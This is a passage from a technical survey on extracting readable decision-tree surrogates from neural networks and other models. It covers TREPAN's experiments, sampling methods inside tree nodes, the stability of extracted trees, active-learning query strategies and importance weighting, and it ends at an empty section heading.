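Craven and Shavlik's 1995 experiments covered four tasks, with at least 1,000 inputs per split and trees of at most 15 internal nodes. The thesis covered six tasks, with 10,000 inputs per node and trees of at most 31 internal nodes. The accuracy figures in the table come from the thesis. C4.5 is a standard tree learner, trained here directly on the true labels.

| Task | Features | Fidelity, 1995 | Fidelity, 1996 | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
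|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 92.4% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% |
| Heart disease | 13 | 94.1% | 96.0% | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% |
| Stress in English words (NETtalk) | 7 | – | 91.0% | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% |
| DNA promoters | 57 | 85.7% | 89.1% | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% |
| Telephone faults | 23 | – | 89.3% | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| Congressional votes | 15 | 95.9% | 96.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% |

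The thesis's summary gives 97.7% for the votes, not 96.8%. The telephone model was an ensemble of 20 networks, which TREPAN could query like a single network.

TREPAN's trees predicted the true labels better than C4.5's on all six tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on four. The networks had evidently learned something that C4.5 missed, and the trees kept much of it. Fidelity on the four shared tasks rose by 0.9 to 3.4 points between the two studies. The thesis version used larger samples, but it also allowed bigger trees, searched more widely for tests, added the local estimates and picked the final tree with held-back data, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the larger samples.

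Both studies measured fidelity on held-out rows of the original data sets, in line with Craven's choice of target. For heart disease, 96.0% means that the tree and the network disagreed on about 12 of 303 patients. This figure does not show how often they agree on unusual combinations of age, blood pressure and test results, although TREPAN generated many of these. The promoter data set contains 468 sequences out of about $2 \times 10^{34}$ possible ones, since each sequence has 57 positions with four possible bases.

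### Removing one component at a time

Craven also ran TREPAN with one part removed or replaced, growing trees to 31 internal nodes and measuring fidelity on held-out rows after each node was added. Two of these experiments changed which inputs the network labeled. One sampled feature values uniformly instead of from the estimated distributions. The other generated no inputs and fitted the tree only to training rows with the network's labels.

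| Task | Uniform sampling | No generated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | not markedly worse | little difference |
| Heart disease | considerably worse | clearly worse |
| Stress in English words | considerably worse | clearly worse |
| DNA promoters | not markedly worse | clearly worse |
| Telephone faults | dramatically worse | better |
| Congressional votes | not markedly worse | little difference |

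The three tasks where uniform sampling did little harm have features with only a few possible values, such as the four DNA bases or a vote for or against, so a uniform distribution is probably not far from the real frequencies. The heart disease and telephone fault tasks include numerical measurements, and uniform sampling often produces values that are rare in practice. In the English task, each of seven positions holds a letter or a blank, which gives about 10 billion possible strings, and uniform sampling makes "q" as common as "e". A tree grown on such inputs uses up its nodes on strings that never occur in English.

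Without generated inputs, fidelity on heart disease and promoters did not rise steadily as the trees grew, and it often fell. This is expected from Craven and Shavlik's argument for querying, because tests lower in the tree are then chosen using very few rows. Heart disease had at most 273 training patients in each run, so more than 97% of the 10,000 inputs at TREPAN's root were generated. The DNA coding task had about 15,000 training rows, more than the 10,000 minimum, so TREPAN generated nothing at the root, and removing the generated inputs made little difference.

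On the telephone task, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when Craven dropped the generated inputs. He attributes this to known dependencies among the features, which independent draws ignore. At least three quarters of the inputs at the root were generated, and the share rose further down the tree as fewer real rows reached each node. The impossible combinations therefore outweighed the real rows in choosing every test. Independent draws also filled the empty corner in the loan example, but they helped there because the combination was possible and the tree had room for a second cut. Craven suggests using a better input model, such as a Bayesian network, that represents the known dependencies explicitly.

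The queries made the telephone tree worse on real telephone faults, but not necessarily on other inputs. The tree with queries may well have agreed with the ensemble more often on the unrealistic combinations, though Craven didn't measure that. This wouldn't matter to most users of a fault-diagnosis tree, since they only meet real faults, but it might matter to an auditor asking what the ensemble does with corrupted records.

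Replacing the local estimates with a single estimate from all the training data made almost no difference on any task. This is surprising because the local estimates are meant to capture dependencies between features. On the telephone task they evidently did not capture enough, since the full version of TREPAN used them and still did worse than the version without queries. The strict significance test may be part of the reason, because it makes TREPAN keep the ancestor's estimate at nodes with few examples. Growing the tree one level at a time, instead of expanding the most promising leaf, also made no noticeable difference to fidelity, but it gave less control over the tree's size.

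Without m-of-n tests, trees with the same number of nodes had lower fidelity on most tasks. On promoters, a single m-of-n test did better than much larger trees of single conditions. Counting nodes favors m-of-n tests, since one node can contain dozens of conditions, but a gap that large suggests that single conditions leave a substantial approximation error.

These experiments help in interpreting later comparisons, because "TREPAN" doesn't always refer to the same method. *NN2Rules* (2022) compares its rule lists with "a simple version of TREPAN" fitted only to the network's training data, without queries. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes work by Dancey and colleagues that keeps TREPAN's sampling but fits an ordinary CART tree to the sampled inputs.

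### A network that predicts exchange rates

For another test, Craven took a network that Weigend and colleagues had trained to predict the dollar–mark exchange rate, without planning to extract a tree from it. The network started with 69 inputs and kept connections to 20 of them. It predicts the next day's return, but Craven used TREPAN to predict only whether that return would be positive or negative.

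The first node brought fidelity on the 216 held-out days to nearly 80%. Adding more nodes, up to 31, hardly changed it. Craven tried minimum samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 and chose the final tree by its agreement with the network on separate validation days. That tree had five internal nodes and a fidelity of about 80% on the held-out days.

Craven attributes the disagreements to the network's predictions clustering around zero. Its output therefore crosses between "up" and "down" many times across the input space, and a small tree can't reproduce all the crossings. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. The tree was right on 60.6% of days and the network on 61.6%, a difference of two days. They disagreed on about 43 days, and since one of them had to be right each time, the network was right on about 22 or 23 of those days and the tree on 20 or 21. Trading on the tree's predictions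 also produced a profit curve close to the network's. Most of the disagreements seem to have been on days when the network's prediction was weak. Craven found the same pattern in a network that controls elevators.

On this reading, the missing 20% is mostly approximation error. But the telephone result suggests there may be another cause. Several of the exchange-rate features are computed from the same series, so drawing them independently must often produce combinations that no market could. If a tree were fitted mainly to those combinations, its agreement with the network on real days would also stop improving, however many queries it had. Craven did not run the version without generated inputs on the exchange-rate problem, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

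Measuring fidelity on fresh generated inputs as well as on the held-out days would also help. If the tree agreed with the network about 80% of the time on both, its limited size would probably explain the disagreement. If it agreed much more often on the generated inputs, the problem would be how TREPAN generated them.

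## Getting enough samples deep in a tree

The simplest way to get inputs for one node is rejection sampling: draw inputs from the whole input space and keep those that pass every test on the path to the node. The kept inputs follow exactly the right distribution, unlike those from TREPAN's sampler below an m-of-n test. But each further test discards more of the draws. In a balanced tree, a node ten levels down receives 1/1,024 of the draws on average, so getting 1,000 inputs takes about a million draws. The smaller branches of uneven splits need even more. If each of ten tests passes 30% of the inputs, about six draws in a million reach the node, and getting 1,000 inputs takes about 170 million draws.

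Discarded draws don't use up the query budget, because the fitter can apply the tree's tests before running the network. But they take computing time, and an algorithm with a fixed number of draws gets too few samples deep in the tree. For example, out of 20,000 draws, only about 20 reach a node that holds 1/1,024 of the probability.

The born-again tree method, which Breiman and Shang proposed in 1996, grows a tree on new inputs that the original model has labelled. According to *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, it finds those inputs by rejection sampling and so adds few of them at the deeper levels.

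### Drawing inputs inside a box

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, avoid rejection by drawing inputs directly inside the node. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs. Component $j$ has a weight $\phi_j$ and, for each feature $i$, a mean $\mu_{ji}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{ji}$. The components are axis-aligned, so the features are independent within each one:

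$$p(x) = \sum_j \phi_j \prod_i \mathcal{N}(x_i;\, \mu_{ji}, \sigma_{ji}^2).$$

Their trees use only single-feature cuts. The tests on a path therefore reduce to at most one lower limit $s_i$ and one upper limit $t_i$ per feature, and the node is a box. Let $a_{ji} = (s_i - \mu_{ji})/\sigma_{ji}$ and $b_{ji} = (t_i - \mu_{ji})/\sigma_{ji}$ be these limits, measured in standard deviations from the component's mean, and let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Because the features are independent within a component, its probability inside the box is a simple product:

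$$m_j = \prod_i \left[\Phi(b_{ji}) - \Phi(a_{ji})\right].$$

A feature without limits contributes a factor of one. By Bayes' rule, an input inside the box came from component $j$ with probability

$$\phi'_j = \frac{\phi_j m_j}{\sum_k \phi_k m_k}.$$

The algorithm picks a component using these new weights. It then draws each feature from that component's normal distribution, truncated to the node's limits, so every sample lands in the node, even deep in the tree.

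Suppose a mixture describes patients by age and systolic blood pressure. The younger group has a mean age of 35 and a mean pressure of 120, and the older group has means of 65 and 135. All the standard deviations are 10. The node contains patients over 55 with a pressure of at most 120.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the mixture | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Share aged over 55 | 0.0228 | 0.8413 |
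| Share with pressure up to 120 | 0.5000 | 0.0668 |
| Share inside the box | 0.0114 | 0.0562 |
| Weight × share inside the box | 0.0080 | 0.0169 |
| New weight | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The box holds about 2.5% of the probability, so rejection would need about 40,000 draws to produce 1,000 inputs, while the direct sampler needs 1,000. If the sampler picks the older group, it draws a random number between $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$ and 1 for age, say 0.40, which corresponds to 62.5 years. For pressure, it draws a number between 0 and 0.067, say 0.03, which corresponds to 116. Without reweighting the groups, the average age in the node would be about 61.5 instead of 65, because too many inputs would come from the younger group's tail.

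Even with the right weights, about a third of the inputs in this node come from that tail, at least two standard deviations above the younger group's mean age. The sampler can generate inputs in any box, even one with no training rows, but those inputs depend on the assumed shape of the tails. The fit is also doubtful when there are many features. The diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used have 384 features and 404 training patients, so even a single component needs 768 means and standard deviations.

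*Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025) generates data more cautiously, drawing points uniformly inside the smallest box around the training rows in each leaf of a random forest. This needs no rejection either, but the points stay close to the training data. In the loan example, a pure leaf never contains both approved and refused applicants, so none of the boxes would extend into the empty corner.

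### What the convergence theorem covers

With direct sampling, the fitter can use as many inputs per node as it can afford. Bastani and colleagues prove that the extracted tree $\hat T$ then approaches the exact greedy tree $T^*$, which is the tree that the same algorithm would build with unlimited samples. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a number of samples per node for which, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

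$$\Pr_{x \sim P}\left[\hat T(x) \ne T^*(x)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $P$ is the fitted input distribution. (The short version of the paper has "=" instead of "≠".) The proof assumes that $P$ has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded region, which requires cutting off the Gaussians' far tails. It also assumes that no two splits tie for best.

The proof works down the tree. If nearly the right inputs reach a node, the estimated benefit of each possible cut is nearly right, so the chosen threshold is close to the ideal one and nearly the right inputs reach the children. The theorem gives no convergence rate for the whole tree, but one step of the proof bounds the error in the proportions used to score the cuts by $4 \ln n / \sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. This bound is 0.87 for 1,000 samples and 0.28 for 20,000, which is too loose to help choose $n$.

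A bigger omission is that $T^*$ may not agree well with the network, since a greedy algorithm can miss the best tree even with unlimited data. Suppose a network approves applicants when exactly one of two features exceeds 0.5, and inputs are spread evenly over the unit square. Any first cut leaves approvals and refusals equally mixed on both sides. The algorithm stops when no cut has any benefit, so $T^*$ is a single leaf that agrees with the network half the time, although three cuts would reproduce the network exactly. A tree grown from a finite sample can do better, because sampling noise makes some arbitrary cut look useful and the cuts below it can then capture the pattern.

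The assumption about ties excludes this network, but the problem can also occur without ties. If the second feature's threshold were 0.45 and the network also approved everyone whose third feature exceeds 0.9, the greedy algorithm would cut on the third feature first. Its two-level tree would agree with the network on 59.5% of inputs, while a two-level tree that ignores the third feature would agree on 95%.

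*Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) shows how to recover a tree efficiently without greedy splitting if the network's internal representations encode the tree's intermediate steps linearly. This requires access to those representations, which queries don't provide.

### Fidelity of the extracted trees

Bastani and colleagues compared their trees with trees from CART, a standard tree learner, which they fitted to the training rows using the original model's outputs as labels. The table shows their results for neural networks and, in the last row, for a pendulum controller that they describe only as a control policy. F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treating the original model's classes as correct. MSE is the mean squared difference between the tree's output and the original model's, so lower is better.

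| Task | Rows | Measure | Tree from generated inputs | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | 366 | F₁ | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | F₁ | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Wine origin | 178 | F₁ | 0.913 | 0.905 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F₁ | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | 398 | MSE | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | 382 | MSE | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Pendulum | 100 | MSE | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The generated inputs helped every time, but often only a little. The breast cancer difference probably amounts to a few patients. The pendulum result is more impressive, since the typical error (the square root of the MSE) fell from about 1.29 to 0.75. All of these data sets are small, and extra inputs should help most when data is scarce.

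A small gain in fidelity can greatly improve how well a tree performs as a controller. On cart-pole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the tree built from generated inputs agreed with the original policy on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree agreed on 83.8%. When used as controllers, the tree built from generated inputs received an average reward of 190.0 and the CART tree received 35.6, compared with 200 for the original policy.

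These fidelity scores were all computed on held-out rows of the original data, so they don't measure how faithful the trees are outside that data's distribution. Bastani and colleagues could have tested this in the diabetes study, which included 402 patients from a second healthcare provider. There, 19% of patients had a diagnosis of mixed hyperlipidemia, compared with 2% at the first provider, so a leaf for patients with that diagnosis would cover nearly ten times the share of patients. But they trained a new random forest on these patients and extracted a new tree from it, and did not check whether the first tree still agreed with the first forest on them.

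The closest they came to testing the tree on unusual inputs was checking its answers to questions from their user study. Some of these questions asked about interventions, such as whether a patient's risk falls if they stop smoking. Changing one feature while keeping the rest can produce combinations that are rare under the fitted mixture. The tree's answers matched the forest's on all four diabetes questions they checked. This is only weak evidence that the two agree on unusual inputs, because each answer depends on an average over many patients.

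### Whether the same tree would come out again

More samples should also make the tree more reproducible. This matters to readers because a split that changes with every new sample reflects the sample more than the network. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with each method and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same node.

| Samples, $n$ | Direct sampling | Born-again trees |
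|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Ten times as many samples barely helped the born-again trees, as expected if few of the extra samples reached the lower nodes. Even with direct sampling, a third of the nodes differed at the larger sample size. The original model was a forest, so trees extracted from neural networks may be more or less stable.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, let the difficulty of each split determine the number of samples. At each node, they compare the best split so far with every alternative by Gini impurity, the probability that two random inputs belong to different classes. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the estimated advantage of the best split over one alternative, with variance $\sigma^2/n$ for a sample of $n$ inputs. The estimate from a fresh sample would differ from $\hat\Delta$ by a roughly normal amount with variance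 $2\sigma^2/n$, because both samples are random. The probability that the fresh sample would favour the alternative is then about

$$p = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

To bring this down to a chosen level $\alpha$, the fitter needs

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 z_\alpha^2}{\hat\Delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the normal cut-off for $\alpha$, as in TREPAN's stopping rule. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and $\alpha$ is 10%, an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,300 inputs, while an advantage of 0.001 takes about 131,000. The algorithm adds inputs until the sum of the probabilities for all remaining alternatives falls below $\alpha$. If two splits are almost equally good, this could go on nearly forever, so it stops at a cap and takes the current best.

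For a deep node, the algorithm adds noise to the training rows that reach it and discards any result that falls outside the node. Because those rows are already inside, it usually rejects far fewer draws than it would if it sampled from the whole space. But the generated inputs all depend on those few rows. In a tree for a depression questionnaire, only 28 of 836 people reach one of the nodes that the algorithm splits, and it may generate up to 500,000 inputs around them. The chosen split may hardly change when the algorithm redraws the noise, but it could still change if the data had included a different 28 people.

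Zhou, Zhou and Hooker grew 100 six-layer trees for each of eight random forests. With a fixed sample nine times the size of the training set, they got between 70 and 100 different trees per forest. With the stability test and a cap of 500,000 inputs per node, they got between 4 and 41, and the most common tree appeared between 13 and 86 times.

The extra inputs did not noticeably improve fidelity. Trees from the stability test, trees from the fixed sample and ordinary CART trees all agreed with the forests about equally often, generally around 80% of the time or more. Agreement was also similar on held-out rows and on newly generated inputs. That comparison, which was missing for Craven's exchange-rate tree, suggests that the trees' limited size caused most of the disagreement here. In a separate simulation, raising the cap from 10,000 to a million inputs produced the same tree structure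 every time, but agreement with the forest stayed at about 95%.

### Testing whole trees and other recent work

Distillation can produce a different tree from each sample, because a different early split changes everything below it. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, therefore compare whole trees. They fit 100 candidate trees, each to its own generated sample, and group those that use the same features in the same positions, ignoring the thresholds. They apply much the same test as before to the average loss of the best tree in each group, and generate more inputs if it isn't clear which tree is best.

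On breast cancer data with trees of depth three, the most common structure appeared in 94% of repeats, compared with 14% for approximation trees and 11% with no stability test. Some of the earlier instability was probably harmless. The features involved include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which measure nearly the same thing, so trees that use different ones may make almost the same predictions.

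At depth seven, the whole-tree test no longer made the structure more stable. With 30 features, there are about 22 billion ways to assign features to the seven splits of a full depth-three tree, and about $10^{188}$ ways for the 127 splits at depth seven. Many candidate trees at that depth perform almost equally well, and telling them apart takes more inputs than anyone can generate.

The sampling distribution also affects stability. Drawing each feature independently made depth-three trees, but not deeper ones, more reproducible than adding noise to real rows did. Zhou, Xu and Hooker explain that independent draws cover more of the input space and so reveal larger differences between candidates, but these differences may involve combinations of features that rarely occur in practice. Someone who tunes the generator for stability could therefore choose a tree based on unrealistic inputs.

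Recent work on split stability mostly concerns trees fitted to ordinary data or to forests, but some of it also applies to queries. Approximation trees repeat their test after each new batch of inputs and stop as soon as it passes, so every check adds a chance of stopping because of a lucky sample. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) develops tests that remain valid no matter how often they are checked. In its simulation, Hoeffding trees, an older method, made many more splits and were less stable. With very large samples, though, they predicted slightly better because the extra splits reduced the approximation error.

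An improvement that takes less computation is to choose splits by Gini impurity instead of entropy, which *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) found to be more stable without reducing performance when labels are scarce. But a rule can also be stable because it keeps making the same mistake. *Stabilizing the Splits through Minimax Decision Trees* (2025) studies a rule that minimises the impurity of the less pure branch, and constructs a case in which, given enough data, the rule almost always splits on the same feature at level after level. The tree therefore need not converge to the right answer, even with unlimited data.

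*Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) shows that more stable features don't always mean more stable predictions. Its method summarises a random forest in a single tree, and every repeat used the same seven features, the ones the forest split on most often. Ordinary decision trees varied much more in which features they used, but their predictions were at least as stable.

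## Querying where the surrogate is uncertain

Even when every generated input reaches the right node, most queries only confirm what the surrogate already gets right. If a tree and a network agree on 95% of a node's inputs, about 19 of every 20 random queries there return the answer the tree would have given. Active sampling uses what the surrogate has learned so far to choose each query, so that more of the answers change the surrogate.

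### Choosing the next query

Uncertainty sampling starts by querying the network on a few random inputs and fitting a first surrogate to the results. The fitter then generates a batch of candidate inputs and picks the one the surrogate scores closest to the boundary between classes. This step uses no queries, because only the surrogate is run on the candidates. The fitter queries the network on the chosen candidate, refits the surrogate and repeats.

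This works less well for trees, whose usual score is the share of each class in a leaf. A tree grown until its leaves are pure gives every input a score of 0 or 1, so no input looks uncertain. In a very small tree, many inputs can look uncertain. Over the whole square, the one-cut loan tree has a leaf in which the network refuses half the inputs. Uncertainty sampling would keep querying that leaf, but more queries can't reduce the error there because it is approximation error.

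In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky draw a committee of models at random from the version space, the set of all models consistent with the answers so far. They then query an input on which the committee splits evenly. A query that cuts the version space in half yields one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. Finding such a query exactly is usually infeasible, but an input that splits the committee evenly approximates it.

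For trees, the fitter can build a committee by fitting each tree to a different random resample of the queries. If one class is clearly more common in an impure leaf, the trees usually agree on that class once the leaf has enough queries, and the fitter stops querying there. In the loan tree's leaf, the two classes are equally common, so the trees would keep disagreeing and the fitter would keep querying.

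Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, keep some randomness in the choice:

1. Draw a candidate $x_t$ from the distribution of interest.
2. Set a query probability $p_t$ according to how much the plausible surrogates differ at $x_t$.
3. Query the network with probability $p_t$, and otherwise discard the candidate.
4. Give each queried input a weight of $1/p_t$ and refit the surrogate to the weighted data.

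An input with a 10% chance of being queried therefore counts ten times, which makes up for the similar candidates that the fitter discarded. Let $Q_t$ be 1 if the fitter queried candidate $t$ and 0 if not. The estimated disagreement of a surrogate $g$ after $T$ candidates is

$$L_T(g) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\mathbf{1}[g(x_t) \ne f(x_t)].$$

On average, $Q_t/p_t$ equals one, so the estimate is right on average for any fixed surrogate, however unevenly the fitter chose its queries.

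### From one feature to many

The saving is greatest with a single feature. Suppose the feature runs from 0 to 1 and the network approves every input above an unknown threshold. Bisection queries 0.5, then the middle of whichever half contains the threshold, and so on. After $n$ queries, the midpoint of the remaining interval is within $2^{-(n+1)}$ of the threshold, so nine queries locate the threshold to within 0.001.

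With $n$ random queries, the gap between the highest refused input and the lowest approved one averages $2/(n+2)$. About 1,000 queries shrink the gap to 0.002, which puts its midpoint within 0.001 of the threshold.

A committee of two thresholds, each drawn at random from the remaining interval, gains about 0.82 bits per query on this problem, so it would need about 11 queries where bisection needs nine. But screening random candidates to find those queries gets slow. When the remaining interval is 0.002 wide, the two thresholds are on average 0.0007 apart, so only about one candidate in 1,500 falls between them. Seung and colleagues point out that the search time grows as the inverse of the error, and that constructing the query directly may be better.

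With more features, the fitter has to locate a whole boundary. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, derive the best possible rates when the boundary is the graph of a function, so that the last feature's threshold depends on the other $d-1$ features. Let $\alpha$ measure how smooth that function is, and let $\kappa$ measure how unreliable the labels become near the boundary, with $\kappa = 1$ for noiseless labels. With $\rho = (d-1)/\alpha$, the error in the worst case falls as

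$$n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+\rho-2)} \text{ with chosen queries}, \qquad n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa+\rho-1)} \text{ with random ones}.$$

A network always gives the same input the same class, so $\kappa = 1$. If the boundary is only Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, then $\alpha = 1$ and the rates become $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ and $n^{-1/d}$.

A rough count explains these rates. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, the fitter divides the first $d-1$ features into $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)}$ cells of width $\varepsilon$ and finds the threshold along one line through each cell. Bisection needs a few queries per cell, while random sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon$.

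For an error of 0.1 with two features, this gives about 10 chosen queries or 100 random ones, ignoring constants. With ten features, it gives about a billion chosen queries or 10 billion random ones. Choosing the queries reduces their number by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$, here ten, however many features there are, so it does little to offset the growth in the number of cells.

The gain looks smaller still for a fixed query budget. With a million queries and two features, the error is about 0.000001 for chosen queries and 0.001 for random ones. With ten features, the errors are about 0.22 and 0.25, respectively.

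The gain is smaller still when people supply the labels, because their answers, unlike a network's, get less reliable near a boundary. With one feature and $\kappa = 2$, which Castro and Nowak consider the most realistic noise level, the rates are $n^{-1}$ for chosen queries and $n^{-2/3}$ for random ones, so bisection's exponential advantage disappears.

These are worst cases over all boundaries of a given smoothness, and a simple boundary can be much easier to find. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, recovered a linear classifier with 64 features almost exactly in 900 queries. They needed only the direction of one flat boundary, which takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of features. They also cite an algorithm by Kushilevitz and Mansour for models that compute a decision tree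 over yes-or-no features. It needs a number of queries polynomial in the number of features, the size of the tree and $1/\varepsilon$, with error measured under a uniform distribution.

The worst case may not matter much for a readable surrogate. If a boundary takes a billion cells to describe, no ten-leaf tree can match it, and approximation error will be the main source of disagreement with the network long before the queries run out.

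### Savings in experiments

Junqué de Fortuny and Martens (2014), in *Active learning-based pedagogical rule extraction*, use the original model's uncertainty instead of the surrogate's. Their method, ALPA, finds training rows that the original model scores with low confidence and generates artificial points around them. It labels those points with the original model and fits a tree or rule set with any standard learner. Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) did something similar for support vector machines (SVMs), placing new points near the support vectors, the training rows that determine the boundary.

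On 25 data sets, with networks, SVMs and random forests as the original models, ALPA's rules had significantly higher accuracy and fidelity than those from ordinary rule induction. This is good evidence that querying near the boundary is better than not querying. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of placing points near the boundary from the effect of having more labelled rows.

ALPA would probably fix the loan tree. Some real applicants have a high income and savings just above 0.5, so the network's score for them is close to zero. ALPA would generate points around these applicants, and the points would fall on both sides of the missing cut, including inside the empty corner. But because ALPA starts from real rows, it would probably miss any approvals deeper in the corner, as TREPAN would with its local estimates.

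Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how many queries it takes to copy models offered through a paid prediction service. For SVMs with curved boundaries, they compared uncertainty sampling with an earlier method by Tramèr and colleagues, which uses several queries to search for each boundary point.

| Data set | Queries, earlier method | Accuracy | Queries, uncertainty sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
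| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The number of queries fell by a factor of 5 to more than 200, but accuracy also fell by three or four points on three of the four data sets, so part of the saving may come from stopping earlier. The paper calls these figures test accuracy, but they are probably agreement with the original SVM, because 98% is far above what classifiers usually achieve on Adult's true labels. The original SVM may have a very simple boundary on Adult, or may give most inputs the same class, which could explain why the result there is so extreme.

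Trees were much harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding method uses extra information from the service, such as which leaf each input reached. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used importance weighting with only class labels, which are all that someone querying a network for its class would get.

| Data set | Queries, with leaf information | Queries, labels only | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
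|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| GSS happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Iris | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |

The paper says that using only labels takes 14 times as many queries. This is roughly true for Adult and the happiness survey, but Iris took only about 1.5 times as many, and the steak survey took fewer. The steak survey's copy was a poor match, though, because its accuracy was 21 points higher than the original's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of test rows. For Adult, the two accuracies are consistent with any agreement between 61% and 99%.

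The query rule may be part of why the method needs so many queries. At each candidate, it compares the current tree with a version that gives that candidate a different class, and it always queries if the change raises the weighted error on past queries by less than a threshold. With the constants that the paper quotes from earlier tree experiments, that threshold is still about 2 percentage points after 250,000 candidates. If the alternative tree changes only one leaf, every candidate that reaches a leaf holding less than 2% of the inputs gets queried, even if the network gave the same answer to every past query there. The rule would then query every candidate if the tree had more than 50 equally common leaves.

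Beygelzimer and colleagues also found modest reductions in the number of labels needed to train trees, in experiments with true labels instead of a network's outputs. They set query probabilities with a committee of ten trees trained on resampled data. The final tree used from 40% of the labels on Adult to 82% on yeast proteins. Its error was at most 0.8 points higher than that of a tree trained on all the labels, and on one small diabetes data set it was 3.1 points lower.

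Approximation error also limits the savings. Let $\eta$ be the error of the best model of the permitted kind, $\varepsilon$ the extra error allowed, and $v$ the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible that kind of model is. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that in the worst case active learning needs at least about $v\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while random sampling needs about $v\eta/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, active learning then saves at most a factor of $1/\eta$, which is about five if the best ten-leaf tree disagrees with the network on 20% of inputs.

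The proof uses random labels, and a network's labels aren't random. But when a tree can't split a coarse leaf any further, the network's answers within that leaf can be effectively random for the tree, so a similar result probably holds for small surrogates.

### Bias from selected queries

Active sampling favours difficult inputs, so the queries no longer reflect how common each kind of input is. Suppose 1,000 candidates reach a leaf that the tree can't divide any further. The network would refuse 900 of them, and the committee members agree about these, so the fitter queries each with probability 0.1. The network would approve the other 100, but the committee members disagree with each other about these, so the fitter queries them all. It ends up with about 90 refusals and 100 approvals.

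An unweighted majority makes this an "approve" leaf, which is wrong for 90% of the inputs. With weights, the 90 refusals count as 900 and the leaf becomes "refuse". A larger tree could separate the two groups, so it would need no weights. Selection bias is therefore most harmful for surrogates that are too small to match the network, which includes most readable ones.

The bias also distorts the fidelity estimate. A "refuse" leaf disagrees with the network on 10% of the candidates but on 53% of the queries. A surrogate can therefore do much worse on its own queries than on a fresh random sample without this being a problem. It is more worrying if fidelity on the fresh sample falls as the fitter adds queries. Castro and Nowak describe a similar pattern in practical active learning, where methods often do well with few labels but fall behind random sampling as the number of labels grows.

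Because the fitter set the query probabilities itself, importance weighting can correct the bias exactly, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains. The correction increases variance. In the example, the number of easy inputs queried varies by about 9 either way, so the weighted count varies by about 90. With a smaller minimum probability, a few heavily weighted queries can dominate the fit.

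Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the weighted fit approaches the best available model as long as every candidate has at least some fixed chance $p_{\min}$ of being queried. Some earlier methods can fail to do so even with unlimited labels. By their proof, the method needs at most $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as random sampling, or 200 times as many for a minimum of 0.1, but in experiments with that minimum it used fewer labels than random sampling. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives new error bounds for importance-weighted learners, whose labelled examples are not independent of one another.

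The weights only restore the distribution the candidates came from. If a generator produced the candidates, the surrogate will fit the generator's distribution. To fit the target distribution instead, the fitter must also multiply each weight by the density ratio $p/q$ from the earlier bound. Points like ALPA's, which are placed deliberately near low-confidence rows, have no query probability.

A simpler remedy is to draw half the queries at random from the target distribution and use no weights. By the earlier mixture argument, disagreement on the target is then at most twice the disagreement on the combined queries. In the leaf above, 190 random queries would add about 171 refusals and 19 approvals, bringing the total to 261 refusals and 119 approvals, so the leaf gets the right class. Some bias remains, but it stays within known limits.

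### Errors far from the boundary

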